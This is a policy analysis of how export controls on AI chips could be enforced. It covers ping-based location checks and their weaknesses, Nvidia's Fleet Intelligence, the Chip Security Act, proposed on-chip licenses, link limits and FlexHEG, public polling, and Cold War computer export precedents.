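To enforce export controls, a verifier needs to know only that a chip is not in a restricted country, not exactly where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates this problem from the general one of locating any chip. The report describes the general problem as unsolved in several respects but recommends building a solution to the narrower one into chips as soon as possible.

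### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply. If a delay stretches the round trip between Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen to 60 milliseconds, the verifier learns only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometers of Singapore. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection might produce the same result. Delay can therefore hide a chip's location, but it can't make the chip seem closer than it is. The check works only if the owner has to produce a fast reply and officials follow up when none arrives.

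Making a distant chip appear close is much harder. The owner could put a relay computer in Singapore, which would receive the random number almost at once. But the relay has no private key, so it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature.

A faster cable can disguise a chip's location only if the verifier relies on typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. "Dark fiber" is spare cable that a company can lease for its own use, avoiding the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS warns that it can make replies faster than a verifier expects, and Avellar and Grunewald add that this could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Suppose public traffic between Shenzhen and Singapore took 45 milliseconds, and a verifier in Singapore treated any reply under 35 as proof that a chip was not in Shenzhen. A chip in Shenzhen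 could pass that test over a private line that took 28 milliseconds, but it would fail if the verifier set the threshold at the physical limit of 26.

Signals in microwave links and hollow fiber travel faster than in ordinary fiber, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round trip then allows for a distance of up to 150 kilometers. If a cautious verifier uses this figure, a reply in 8 milliseconds would mean the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away, which still rules out Shenzhen.

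The method also depends on two assumptions that have nothing to do with the speed of light.

The location check assumes that the private key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could install it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then pass the check. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests, but the method would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

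The location check assumes that the reply times reported by the landmarks are accurate. A person who controls a landmark can report any reply time they like, but using several landmarks with different operators makes the result harder to falsify.

Each chip has its own key, so one chip that is where it should be can't produce the signatures of a hundred missing ones. The thousands of replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have produced a valid signature. A landmark requires one every time, whereas an inspector can forget to switch on a server or be fooled by a label.

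The main gap is that only a running, connected chip can reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. If the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are still in boxes, landmarks could not locate them. A smuggler could also take chips to China before anyone installed them, so the verifier would never receive a first reply. Officials would notice only if the rules set a deadline for each chip to report.

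### How pings compare with other checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the main ways to check a chip's location. The weaknesses in the table also draw on work by IAPS and by Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data center | Takes a lot of staff time; the owner can stage the scene |
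| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips that the inspector selects | The owner can send replicas or swap serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Cameras or staff show the inspector the equipment | AI can generate convincing fake video |
| Inventory management | Records or software list the equipment | The owner can falsify the data |
| GPS | The chip works out its position from satellite signals | An attacker can fake the signals with equipment costing about $200; walls can block them |
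| Network surroundings | The verifier uses the networks or radio transmitters around the chip | Attackers can manipulate the signals and network data |
| Ping | A landmark times the chip's signed reply | Works only when the chip is running and connected |

Pings are the least precise way of locating a chip electronically. According to IAPS, GPS can be accurate to about 3 meters, and delay-based methods such as pings to between 10 and 1,000 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET's best case is about 20 miles (32 kilometers), which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data center from its neighbor.

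CSET's assessment requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind the assessment, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

Avellar and Grunewald are more positive about mail-in inspections. They suggest that BIS could pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If an owner had sold 10 percent of its chips and BIS asked for 20, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one was missing. Data centers already swap out some chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent each year. The method would be more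 secure if the embassy could switch on the chips and check their signatures.

### Costs and recommendations

The published cost estimates differ. IAPS estimated that setting up a delay-based system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same IAPS report, give under $1 million for firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The lower estimate may be for a much smaller network.

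Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is only $12.50 a year per chip when spread over a million chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." It also ran more than 10 million simulations of pings and physical inspections under different assumptions, and pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

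Following up on failed checks could cost more than running the servers. If a million chips had to report each month and 1 percent failed the check because of repairs, network faults or storage, BIS would have 10,000 unexplained failures to follow up each month. Many would come from the same few data centers, which would make them easier to sort out, but BIS is already short of investigators.

CSET concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. A check can help investigators without catching every smuggler. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly presents delay-based checks as a useful early warning, even if they aren't completely secure.

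CSET recommends that, if policymakers go ahead, BIS first let companies choose among methods. After a trial period, BIS could require the best ones or continue to let companies choose. CSET also wants a single organization to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Having one organization do this would help because manufacturers usually know little about resales.

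CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran them, because a failed check could implicate one of its customers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for data centers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as free and open source. It lets customers see all their GPUs in one place, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically.

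Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses a small program, or agent, on the customer's server to collect data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence combines this data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the equipment is.

How easily a customer could cheat this check depends on which reply Nvidia times. If Nvidia times the chip's own signed answer, a distant chip cannot appear close. If it times an ordinary message from the agent, a customer could run a copy of the agent in Kuala Lumpur and forward only the identity check to a chip in Shenzhen. The identity check would succeed and the delay would be right for Kuala Lumpur, even though the chip was in Shenzhen.

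On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it "will require" the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" based outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes describes the requirement as already in force, but Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

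The new requirement covers cloud companies like Megaspeed, but not other foreign buyers, such as universities and companies that use chips in their own data centers. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip from working. When Nvidia introduced the agent, it described the software as read-only and unable to change a GPU's settings or operation. An operator could remove the agent and still run its chips at full speed. Nvidia could respond by refusing to sell that operator more chips, which would matter a great deal to a growing cloud business but very little to a smuggler who already has enough.

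The announcement came a day before House members questioned Jensen Huang about diversion, while Congress was considering a law on location checks. Nvidia may have hoped to show that it could deal with the problem itself. The announcement turned a function that Nvidia had offered as a convenience into a requirement for some customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required chips classified under 3A090 and computers classified under 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

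The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its central provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Secretary would have to require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The requirement would also cover reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It would apply only as far as practicable, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law.

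A "chip security mechanism" doesn't have to be in the chip, so the term is misleading. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures such as periodic visits to the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and pings as the three main options. Commerce could therefore carry out the act without requiring any new function in an H200. If it accepted companies' statements alone, the act would add little to the certifications that exporters already provide.

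Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies would choose, though Commerce could require additional methods. Rehman reads the March text as leaving the decision to Commerce. Both could be right in practice, since Commerce could issue a rule that lets companies choose, as CSET recommends for the trial period.

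Rehman also objects to the word "periodic." A data center that knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide evidence, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice. The alleged staging of replica servers for the Super Micro inspections supports this. Rehman considers a year too long, given how fast AI is advancing, and points out that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

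**Kill switches and geofencing.** The act includes a disclaimer that nobody may interpret it as requiring functions that would "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing makes a device behave differently depending on where it is. Nvidia could still add such a function voluntarily, and the disclaimer would not by itself stop BIS from seeking one under some other power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, states that the act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but the passage it quotes is only the disclaimer.

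The difference matters to a foreign buyer because a ban would mean the chip has no off switch, while the disclaimer means only that this law is not a reason to build one.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill's negotiated text on December 8.

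The US defense bill contains the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report. Together, the three bills target smuggling, sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and exports of chipmaking equipment. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

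The act is not yet law, and the president would still have to sign the defense bill. If the final version keeps the one-year deadline in the March version, Commerce could wait until about December 2027 before requiring any location check.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

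Public evidence supports Foster on the basic technology. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a simple prototype for the H100, and that Nvidia's location technology will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia then showed with Fleet Intelligence that it can collect location estimates from many chips. But customers had installed Fleet Intelligence voluntarily, so these examples don't show that a system would work against an owner trying to cheat.

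AI Frontiers suggests that a firmware update may be enough to add a location check to existing chips. An honest data center would probably install the update, but the owner of a smuggled H100 could keep the old firmware. A new law could therefore make future smuggling easier to detect but would do little to find chips already in China.

### Would tracking weaken security or sales?

In a delay-based check, the chip only signs a number and sends it back. Transformer notes that this does not reveal customers' data or the chip's exact location. The check is therefore less intrusive than the kill switch Nvidia warns about when it argues that hidden controls would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies would supply the proof of location themselves, and that data centers without an internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

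Those replies don't remove every security risk. New firmware that answers messages from outside could contain bugs, and it would run close to the key that proves the chip's identity. The registry could be a more attractive target than the chips, because a list of where hundreds of thousands of AI chips are and who owns them would be useful to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. The timing data may locate a chip only to within 32 kilometers, but the registry might contain street addresses. An independent operator would reduce Nvidia's conflict of interest but would also have to protect the registry.

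The commercial objection is that foreign customers will avoid American chips if they suspect Washington is tracking the chips. China's summons of Nvidia in 2025 shows that this could happen, but is weak evidence about customers elsewhere. A disclaimer about kill switches might reassure a buyer in Brazil or Thailand more than it would Chinese officials.

IAPS argues that location checks could help sales by reducing the need to restrict whole countries. This argument became more relevant in November 2026, when BIS introduced its license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. A data center that could show its chips were still in Malaysia would have a better case for a license, and BIS might eventually relax the requirement for companies that accept checks.

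Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get chips approved. But he worried that the new rules would slow sales to customers who had already passed screening, and could end up "vilifying an entire region." A seller in his position would welcome checks in place of a license application, but not in addition to one, because they would delay sales further.

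Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible on a large scale and that a chip's location means little without context. The claim about scale looks weaker now that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The lack of context is still a serious limitation, especially since the November 2026 rule on renting. For example, a B200 in Kuala Lumpur can answer every ping within 8 milliseconds while a company in Shenzhen uses it remotely to train a model.

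## Proposals for chips that enforce rules on use

To block forbidden uses, rather than only report its location, a chip would need a rule it can test, trustworthy measurements to check against that rule, a way to stop or slow its own work, and protection from an owner trying to remove the restriction. Current data-center chips have some of the necessary parts, such as signed firmware and built-in keys, but no AI chip on sale is known to combine them all.

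### The 2023 request for comment

In the October 2023 rule that set today's thresholds, BIS also asked the public for ways to keep chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. As an incentive, BIS said it could exempt chips with such a limit from 3A090 and 4A090.

BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips. The chips could exchange data with one another at full speed, but the product's connection to the outside would carry at most 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would hold a private key in a tamperproof part of its silicon and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set.

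A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would greatly slow training across several sets of chips but still let each set generate text at high volume. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion weights. If several sets trained it together in the usual way, each would have to share its proposed changes to the weights after every training step. At two bytes per weight, that is about 1.3 trillion bytes, which would take 22 minutes to send under the limit. DeepSeek's own training run completed a step about every 20 seconds. A set generating a million tokens of text per second would send out only about 4 megabytes per second.

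A single set of 256 chips could still train models. At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, it would finish V3's main training run in about 14 months. BIS wanted to allow training at "a small or medium scale" while blocking the largest runs.

BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand. It has not created the exemption, and its January 2026 conditions for the H200 don't require such a limit. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treated the request as a sign of official interest and urged chipmakers to start early, but BIS had not promised to reward companies that spent money on the feature.

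The idea still appears in proposals for international agreements on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Five include limits on communication between chips, four include kill switches, and three include expiring licenses in firmware. Seven also provide for inspectors.

### Three designs and their readiness

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" ones have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

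| Design | What goes in | What the chip checks | What happens on failure | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiring license | A signed file that allows a set amount of work | The signature, the chip's identity, the license number and the work done so far | The chip stops or becomes very slow | Requires R&D |
| Link limit | A list of partner chips, or a maximum number | The identity of each chip that tries to connect | The link stays slow or closed | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for limits on outside equipment |
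| FlexHEG | A set of rules that authorized parties can update | Data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip | A second processor blocks the work; tampering erases keys and can destroy the chip | Requires R&D |

### Licenses that expire

An operating license is a small digital file that a chip needs in order to run. It is separate from a BIS export license, although BIS could make one a condition of the other. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

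1. The owner requests a license from an issuer, which could be the chipmaker or a regulator. The issuer signs a file that contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of work.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can change.
3. The chip confirms that the identity number is its own and that the license number is higher than the last one it accepted. This prevents the owner from copying a license to another chip or using it twice.
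4. A meter in the chip deducts work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until it receives a new license.

In one version, which Ansari attributes to the think tank RAND, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance, so a job that took a day would take more than three months.

The meter could measure arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy use or clock cycles. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, an allowance of 4.7 million billion cycles would last 30 days, whether the chip was running a chatbot or a weather forecast.

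If someone smuggled such a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen, it would keep working until the license ran out. The issuer could then refuse to renew the license, but only if it knew the chip had moved. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes solving this by requiring new chips to prove their location before they can function. Shorter licenses would shorten the time a smuggled chip kept working, but would require more renewals. With monthly licenses, a data center with 100,000 chips would need 1.2 million renewals a year.

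CNAS suggests that manufacturers could start with a firmware update that adds a license check to exported chips. The chips would also have to reject older firmware, or their owners could reinstall a version without the check.

A stronger version would build the check into the chip's circuits. Ansari describes a design with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling some circuitry that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also has to resist attacks that manipulate its voltage or infer its secrets from its power use.

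### Limits on how many chips can connect

In BIS's example, the manufacturer would decide which chips belong together when it assembles the product. O'Gara and colleagues call this a "fixed set" and compare it with an adjustable cap, under which each chip would check another chip's identity before exchanging data with it and would accept only a limited number of partners. A regulator could raise that limit for an approved company with a signed message. If the regulator lowered the limit, the chips would close some of their links.

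An adjustable cap would also make repairs easier. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate found for Nvidia chips, a set of 256 would lose about one chip a year, and a fixed set would need a secure way to add each replacement.

A chip can detect only its direct connections, so it can't easily determine how large the whole cluster is. One solution is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give the keys only to authorized chips. Blackwell chips can already encrypt these links to protect customers' data, but they have no rule that prevents the owner from adding an unauthorized chip.

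Owners could try to get around the limit by routing data through the server's main processor, which would be slower. They could also tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between sets. If one bridge per set were enough, an owner with 10,000 chips in sets of 256 would have to tamper with only 40 chips.

New training methods are a more serious problem because they need no tampering. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a 1-gigabyte-per-second link can carry 2.3 trillion bytes, more than the 1.3 trillion in an update for a model the size of V3. INTELLECT-1 suggests that BIS's example limit could become too loose, but it had only 10 billion weights, so it does not show that the method works for frontier models.

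A limit of 10 megabytes per second would be much harder to get around, since the same update would take 37 hours. It would still be fast enough for text, but loading V3 onto the chips in 8-bit form would take almost 19 hours, and video services might not work at all.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic than Ansari about link limits. They think minor changes to existing technology could restrict a group of 128 chips in this way. But they assume that inspectors can enter the data center and monitor the equipment, which fits Ansari's "near-term" rating for limits outside the chip. BIS has no inspectors stationed in Malaysian data centers, so it would need limits inside the chip, which Ansari considers speculative.

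### Programmable guarantees

An operating license and a link limit each enforce one kind of rule. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system called FlexHEG that could enforce many kinds. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

FlexHEG would add a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the systems it connects to. This processor could read all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. A sealed enclosure would protect the AI chip, its memory, and the guarantee processor from tampering.

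Suppose the rules prohibited training any model with more than 10^25 operations unless it had passed a safety test. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip and send signed totals to the others, so the developer couldn't hide a large run by spreading it over many chips. If the total exceeded the limit without a valid test result, the guarantee processors would stop the training. They could also prove to an outsider that a run had stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its exact size.

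The rules would be software, so the parties in charge could change them without replacing the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that each guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner did not install it. Owners could then not avoid a new rule for long by keeping the old firmware. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner alone or a group of governments could change the rules.

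If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the system would erase the keys the chip uses to sign its claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that disabling the chip matters when the system has to guarantee future behavior, because the chip must stop working before an attacker can bypass the rules.

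Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. It is still unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. On an H100, it might have to handle 900 gigabytes per second of link traffic. The enclosure would also make cooling and repairs harder, and a false alarm could interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

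CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions of such functions. Ansari adds another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If serious work began in January 2027, the first products would therefore arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become common between 2032 and 2034.

### Why a chip cannot recognize purpose

None of these designs would directly detect that someone was using a chip for a weapons program. When a chip multiplies the row (2, 3) by the column (4, 5), it gets 23 whether the numbers represent words, air pressure or the temperature inside a warhead. The purpose depends on what people do with the result, and the chip has no information about that.

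A chip can detect some signs of the type of work it is running. Large training runs keep many chips close to their top speed for weeks and send data between them in regular patterns. Physics simulations often use 64-bit numbers, while AI models usually need 16 bits or fewer. But a climate model and a weapons simulation can look the same by these measures, and so can a civilian and a military chatbot.

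Owners can also disguise their work by adding useless calculations to change the pattern or by dividing a job into smaller ones. Ansari cites an analysis of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

A weapons laboratory might not need a large training run, because it could download a civilian model and adapt it with extra training. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, 1 percent would take 100 H800 chips about 11 days.

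Mistakes would disrupt honest customers' work. If a detector wrongly stopped 5 percent of permitted jobs, a data center that ran 10,000 of them a day would have 500 stopped daily. A detector that only reported suspicious work would cause less disruption, but someone would have to investigate the reports.

The three designs check things simpler than a customer's intent. An operating license shows that someone has approved the chip's use, and a link limit restricts how many chips can work together. FlexHEG can count operations and check for approvals or test results. People still have to judge the customer's intent, and a customer who obtained a license for medical research could use the chip for something else.

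Avellar and Grunewald also base their end-use checks on records instead of signals from the chip. For example, an auditor could compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, and an unusually large order from a small biology laboratory would be a warning sign. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because a front company can invent a business that explains its need for chips.

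### Navigation receivers and thermal cameras

Two other exported products have had built-in limits for years, and they show when such limits work.

A satellite navigation receiver can guide a car or a missile. During the Cold War, Western export rules led manufacturers to program civilian receivers to stop giving a position above about 18,000 meters and 1,000 knots (515 meters per second). Current missile-technology controls use a threshold of 600 meters per second for airborne receivers. An airliner flies at about 250 meters per second, while a long-range ballistic missile reaches several thousand. The receiver can calculate its own speed and height from the satellite signals, so it can apply the rule without information about what it is attached to.

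This is a technical use restriction, because the receiver works normally until it passes the limit. However, cruise missiles and most drones fly slowly enough to stay below it, and engineers can write their own receiver software without a limit. Some manufacturers made their receivers stop when they exceeded either the speed or the altitude limit, so even slow scientific balloons lost their position above 18,000 meters.

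Many thermal cameras, which make images from heat, run at no more than nine frames per second because US export rules are more lenient for those models. That is fast enough to find a leak in a building's insulation. But a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour moves about 3 meters between frames, compared with less than 1 meter at 30 frames per second. This makes the camera much less useful for aiming at a moving target. The limit is a performance cap because it slows the camera equally for every user.

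The control list also makes an exception for certain night-vision cameras in passenger cars, provided they have a mechanism that stops them from working if someone removes them from the vehicle. Manufacturers get easier exports in return for a technical restriction on use, and BIS suggested the same arrangement for AI chips in 2023.

In each case, the device can enforce a limit that separates most permitted uses from the main forbidden one, with little loss to ordinary customers. A military chatbot needs the same speed, memory and links between chips as a civilian one, so no similar limit on AI chips would separate them. A limit on the number of linked chips comes closest, because a hospital analyzing scans needs far fewer than a company training a frontier model. But AI developers can find ways to train with slower links, whereas a ballistic missile has to fly fast to reach a distant target.

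### Why export rules don't require these functions

BIS can hardly require a function that no manufacturer has shown to work against an owner determined to bypass it. Congress has not pushed for one, and the Chip Security Act expressly does not require kill switches or geofencing. Manufacturers have little reason to develop a feature that customers may dislike unless it lets them sell more chips.

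CNAS therefore recommended that the Commerce Department promise in advance that chips with specified security features would have access to export markets. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggested a way to do this under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS would have lowered the limit of 1,700 H100s that buyers in suspected smuggling hubs could import without a full license, but kept the original limit for chips with a "High Security" certification. That rule is no longer in force, but BIS could make a similar offer in Malaysia and the other countries it added to its license requirement in November 2026.

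### Objections and replies

Nvidia and others have warned about hidden off switches in chips. CNAS answers that enforcing rules on a chip doesn't require secret monitoring or back doors. With an operating license, the owner knows about the restriction and loads each license file, so nobody needs remote access to the chip.

A chip that stops working without a new license depends on the license issuer. If hackers took the issuer offline until licenses expired, hospitals and laboratories could lose their computing power. If they stole its signing key, they could issue licenses for every smuggled chip. Longer licenses and backup issuers would reduce the risk from an outage, though longer licenses would also let smuggled chips run longer.

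Owners could also attack the chips physically. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a government would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument when the goal is to limit frontier training, which takes thousands of chips, but a weapons laboratory that needs only a few dozen might find the effort worthwhile.

Foreign customers may refuse to buy chips that the United States could disable, and China has already questioned the H20 on these grounds. O'Gara and colleagues reply that reliable restrictions could let the United States permit some exports it would otherwise forbid. They concede that officials would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

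*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests ways to build trust between rival countries. Experts from each side could review an open design, or each side could supply its own guarantee processor and have the chip lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 devices. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. These measures would add cost, and they assume that the rivals have already agreed to cooperate.

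A government that controlled the licenses could withhold them to win a trade dispute, punish a critic or protect a favored company. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because many countries would not accept that much foreign control over their computers. Petrie and colleagues propose that several governments must approve decisions and that no later rule could forbid certain uses.

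Shared control fits a treaty better than it fits US export rules. If every member had to approve a license, any member, not just the United States, could shut down a customer's chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, other governments could keep those chips running over US objections.

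## The belief that chips are generic computing power

Arguments about export controls often treat AI chips as interchangeable units of computing power. If they were, a buyer who couldn't get one chip could use another, and controls on AI chips would amount to controls on ordinary computers. Jensen Huang made a similar claim in October 2026 when he called Nvidia's AI chips "fungible," according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. He meant that many customers could use them for many jobs, which would make them good collateral for loans. BIS treats different chips similarly when it adds up their TPP.

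### What polls show

Polls show that most Americans want to limit chip sales to China, but they don't measure how people think the chips work. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) reports that 60 percent supported the Chip Security Act, 15 percent opposed it and 24 percent were not sure. The pollsters described the act in one sentence, so people who had never heard of AI chips could still give an opinion.

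Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, concluded in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that "voters understand advanced AI chips primarily as a national security concern." The poll found that 64 percent ranked restricting sales for security reasons above helping American companies sell more. That result shows which of the two goals voters preferred, but none of the questions tested what they understood about the chips.

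The think tank American Compass (2026), which favors a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters. Fifty-eight percent wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33 percent would allow less advanced chips, and 9 percent would allow the best ones. The pollsters first explained the arguments on each side and then offered older chips as a compromise. Respondents could evidently distinguish between chips once someone had explained the difference, but they may not have known about it beforehand.

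Many of these answers probably reflect attitudes toward China more than beliefs about chips. In 2020, before the AI chip controls existed, 74 percent of Americans wanted to prohibit sales of high-tech products to China, according to CSIS. In March 2026, 7 in 10 wanted to prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products, although only 42 percent were following news about US-China relations at least somewhat closely (Montanaro 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*).

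Poll results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. In Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025), 44 percent neither approved nor disapproved of restricting China's access to critical technologies, and 40 percent approved. American Compass gave respondents no neutral option on chip exports.

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey that measured awareness only of company names. In it, 54 percent of registered voters had heard of Nvidia, compared with 96 percent for Amazon and Google. Only 1.8 percent claimed to know a company that the researchers had made up, so most respondents seem to have answered honestly. But some people know Nvidia only from video games, and others may know a fair amount about chips without recognizing the name.

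None of these polls included a question about whether a laptop processor can do an AI chip's job, or whether most chips need a license for China, so they can't show how many people see chips as generic computing power. That view is easier to find in the history of export controls and in the arguments of companies and campaigners.

### The Cray in New Delhi

This belief may come partly from how governments controlled computers before AI chips existed. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of fast computers, mainly to keep them from the Soviet bloc. These machines were expensive and rare, and their owners could program them for almost anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a supercomputer India wanted as able to "predict weather or design nuclear weapons."

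India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but American officials worried that the technology could reach the Soviet Union, which had close ties to India. In October 1987, after long negotiations, the United States agreed to a $20 million sale. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14.

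The sale also came with limits on use. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States blocked using the Cray for space and nuclear research and kept the machine under direct US security until 1994. Geospatial World describes a US-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they processed. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne radar image on its own computer, but it could not realistically use the much faster Cray.

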